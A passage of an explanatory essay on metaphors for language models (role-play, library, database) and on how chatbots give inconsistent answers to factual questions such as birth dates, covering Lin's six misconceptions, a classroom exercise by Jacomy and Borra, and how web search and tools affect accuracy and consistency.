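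On the **role-play** view, a model plays a part, usually that of a helpful assistant, and improvises its lines. This view is closely related to the idea of a model as a simulator, and Lin prefers to say that models simulate discourse and the performance of tasks. An improvising actor who has named a birthday will stick to it for the rest of the scene, but may choose a different one the next night. Similarly, a chatbot tends to repeat an earlier answer that is still in its context, but the birthday given for Sumrall changed from one new chat to the next.

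The role-play metaphor therefore predicts consistency within a conversation and allows for inconsistency between conversations. It doesn't predict that replacing "precise" with "exact" in a question will change the date the model gives, or which dates will stay the same. It also suggests an actor who knows the truth and is pretending, so users may mistake an ordinary failure of recall for deception. To avoid this, they have to imagine a role with no actor behind it, which makes the metaphor harder to apply.

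**The library.** People who call language models a cultural technology group them with writing, printing and libraries, as ways of using what other people have written. This draws attention to who wrote the training text and who controls access to it. On a question like Green's birthday, however, the library comparison leads to much the same prediction as the database metaphor. A reader who opens the same reference book twice will find the same date. Two catalogue searches with different terms might lead to books that disagree, but the reader could see which book gave each date. A model working from its weights can give a date that no source contains.

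None of these replacements is clearly better for factual questions. The parrot metaphor best conveys that wording can matter, and the compression metaphor best explains answers that are nearly right. But none of them helps a user who has been given a single date judge whether the model gives that date consistently.

### Describing behaviour instead

The last option is to drop the metaphor and report what the model does. An evaluator could report separately how often GPT-4.1 answered SimpleQA questions correctly in the original wording, in at least one wording and in every wording, instead of writing that it knows 38 per cent of the answers. Readers could then see how much the score depends on wording, which they can't tell from the word "knows".

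Technical descriptions still contain metaphors. "Retrieval" comes from libraries and databases, and "recall" comes from human memory. Such terms do less harm when a test defines them. Calderon and colleagues' "recall failure" means that a model passed one set of questions and failed another. A reader who dislikes the comparison with memory can ignore it and still understand the result.

The main weakness is that most people can't do much with the figures. They can't tell from a SimpleQA score whether to believe an answer about Green, and a new model may replace the tested one within months. They need a rule they can apply to a single answer. A reasonable rule would be to treat an unsupported date as a suggestion, ask again in a new chat with quite different wording, and look the date up if it matters. Asking again can reveal an error but can't rule one out, since models sometimes repeat the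 same wrong answer.

Measured behaviour is therefore the best basis for research papers and companies' product claims, because their readers need to compare models and check results. For everyday use, a familiar metaphor with this rule is probably more practical than searching for a perfect one.

### Lin's six misconceptions

Lin takes six common claims about language models and identifies what is true in each and which distinction it leaves out. He doesn't look for a perfect metaphor either.

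| Misconception | What is true in it | What people confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete or stochastic parrots | Pretraining teaches them to predict the next token | How developers train a model and what the finished product can do |
| Models give the average of the internet | They learn probabilities from a huge body of text | The range of possible outputs and one particular output |
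| Models just memorise their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | The weights, the prompt and outside storage |
| Models remember everything about a user, or nothing | Weights stay fixed during use, but a product may save information separately | The same three kinds of memory |
| Tuning is a filter that developers can remove | Some products do add filters around the model | Changes to the weights and filters outside them |
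| Models think like people, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence at a task and being an agent |

The database metaphor is closest to the third misconception and the knowing-agent metaphor to the sixth. Lin replies to the third that most output recombines patterns from many sources, so people should check case by case whether a model has copied a passage. For the sixth, he advises people to ask which tasks a system can do reliably and what kind of agency they assume it has.

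His distinction between possible outputs and one particular output helps with part of the problem of inconsistent retrieval. Someone who has seen one date for Green has seen one of several that the model might have given. But rewording the question changes the probabilities themselves, so a user who repeated one wording a thousand times could still have a misleading picture of how the model would answer another.

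The list of six doesn't include the belief that a model has one answer to each question, however the user words it. It should, because both original metaphors encourage that belief. Lin comes close to addressing it when he recommends that evaluators check whether a capability survives small changes and report the prompts and settings they used. But his paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't test whether people who learn these distinctions use language models better.

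### Showing people the inconsistency

Jacomy and Borra think that people will learn more from seeing a model contradict itself than from reading about it. They suggest a classroom exercise that takes a few minutes:

1. Choose someone who has a Wikipedia page but isn't very famous.
2. Ask a chatbot for the person's birth date several times, opening a new chat each time.
3. Compare the dates.
4. Ask whether the chatbot knows the date with certainty, again in several new chats.

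Teachers may have to try several names to get inconsistent answers. In April 2024, Mistral's chatbot gave consistent and correct birthdays for Sumrall and some others but contradicted itself about Karen Minnis and Nakayama Miki. ChatGPT was inconsistent about every name Jacomy and Borra tried from their list of GPT-4's least consistent cases.

They call the exercise a critical technical practice, the former AI researcher Philip Agre's term for combining technical work with criticism of it. They also compare it to breaching experiments, in which sociologists broke everyday rules to make people notice them. The exercise breaks the rule that people ask a chatbot once and accept the answer.

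The argument is plausible, but Jacomy and Borra report no test of the exercise's effect on students, and no comparison with reading the stochastic parrots paper, which they expect to work less well. Chen and colleagues' second experiment offers some indirect support. People who had watched the companion video rated models' cognitive capacities at 5.83 on average if they hadn't yet worked with Theta's replies, and 5.41 if they had. Among those who had watched the tool video, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79. A short experience with an unreliable model can lower people's opinion of what models can do, although Chen and colleagues made Theta far less reliable than most real products.

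The aim isn't quite to lower people's opinion of chatbots, either. A student who sees five birthdays for Sumrall might decide that chatbots are useless for facts, which would be wrong for facts about someone like Steve Jobs. The names are deliberately difficult, so a good lesson would include some easy ones for comparison. It should also include reworded prompts, because repeating one prompt could leave students thinking that the variation is only random.

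A proper test could assign some classes to the exercise and others to a reading, then a few weeks later give all the students factual questions to answer with a chatbot. It should measure how often students reword a question or check a source, and whether they do so more for obscure facts, because students might describe language models more accurately afterwards and still accept the first answer they get.

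### When the database is real

The exercise may also fail on a chatbot that searches the web, because it can look up Sumrall's birthday on Wikipedia each time. Part of the database metaphor is then literally true, because the documents are stored outside the model, people can correct them without retraining it, and the product can show where an answer came from. Answers from Google's Gemini sometimes included a note that sources gave different dates, much as a database might return two conflicting records.

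The metaphor still doesn't describe the whole product. A language model usually decides whether to search, and otherwise it answers from its weights. If it searches, it turns the question into search terms, chooses among the results and writes a reply. Rewording the question can affect each of these steps. "Eva Green birthday" and "Eva Green exact date of birth" might bring up different websites, and the websites themselves can change between searches.

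There is good evidence that search and other tools make answers more accurate. Lin cites a test in which PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads scientific papers, answered questions about them. It was right in 85.2 per cent of the answers it gave, while human experts with internet access scored 73.8 per cent. On a set of questions about genes, GeneGPT, which can query public databases, scored 0.83 out of 1, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

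These tests didn't measure whether answers stayed the same under rewording, but high accuracy does limit how inconsistent a system can be. Suppose that each question has one correct answer and that an assistant gets a share *a* of them right in each of two wordings. The questions on which it makes a mistake in at least one wording can't exceed 2(1 − *a*), so

share of questions with matching answers ≥ 1 − 2(1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1

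If an assistant answers 90 per cent of questions correctly in each of two wordings, its answers to the two wordings must agree on at least 80 per cent of the questions. If it answers 60 per cent correctly in each, the minimum is 20 per cent. Actual agreement may be much higher in both cases, since the assistant might make the same mistakes in both wordings.

There is much less direct evidence on consistency. Search made Atlas more consistent in Hagström and colleagues' tests, but Atlas is a small research model and the tests date from 2023. Jacomy and Borra's look at Gemini was informal and dates from April 2024. Neither result shows how often a current assistant contradicts itself when it searches the web. Researchers could repeat the paraphrase studies with search turned on, and ask each version of a question several times to separate the effect of rewording from changes in the search results.

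Products that query a structured database should be easier to test. If the model turns both "When was Eva Green born?" and "What is Eva Green's exact birth date?" into the same query, the database will return the same date. The model might still write the wrong query or misreport the result, but developers can save each query and compare it with the reply to see which error made two answers conflict.
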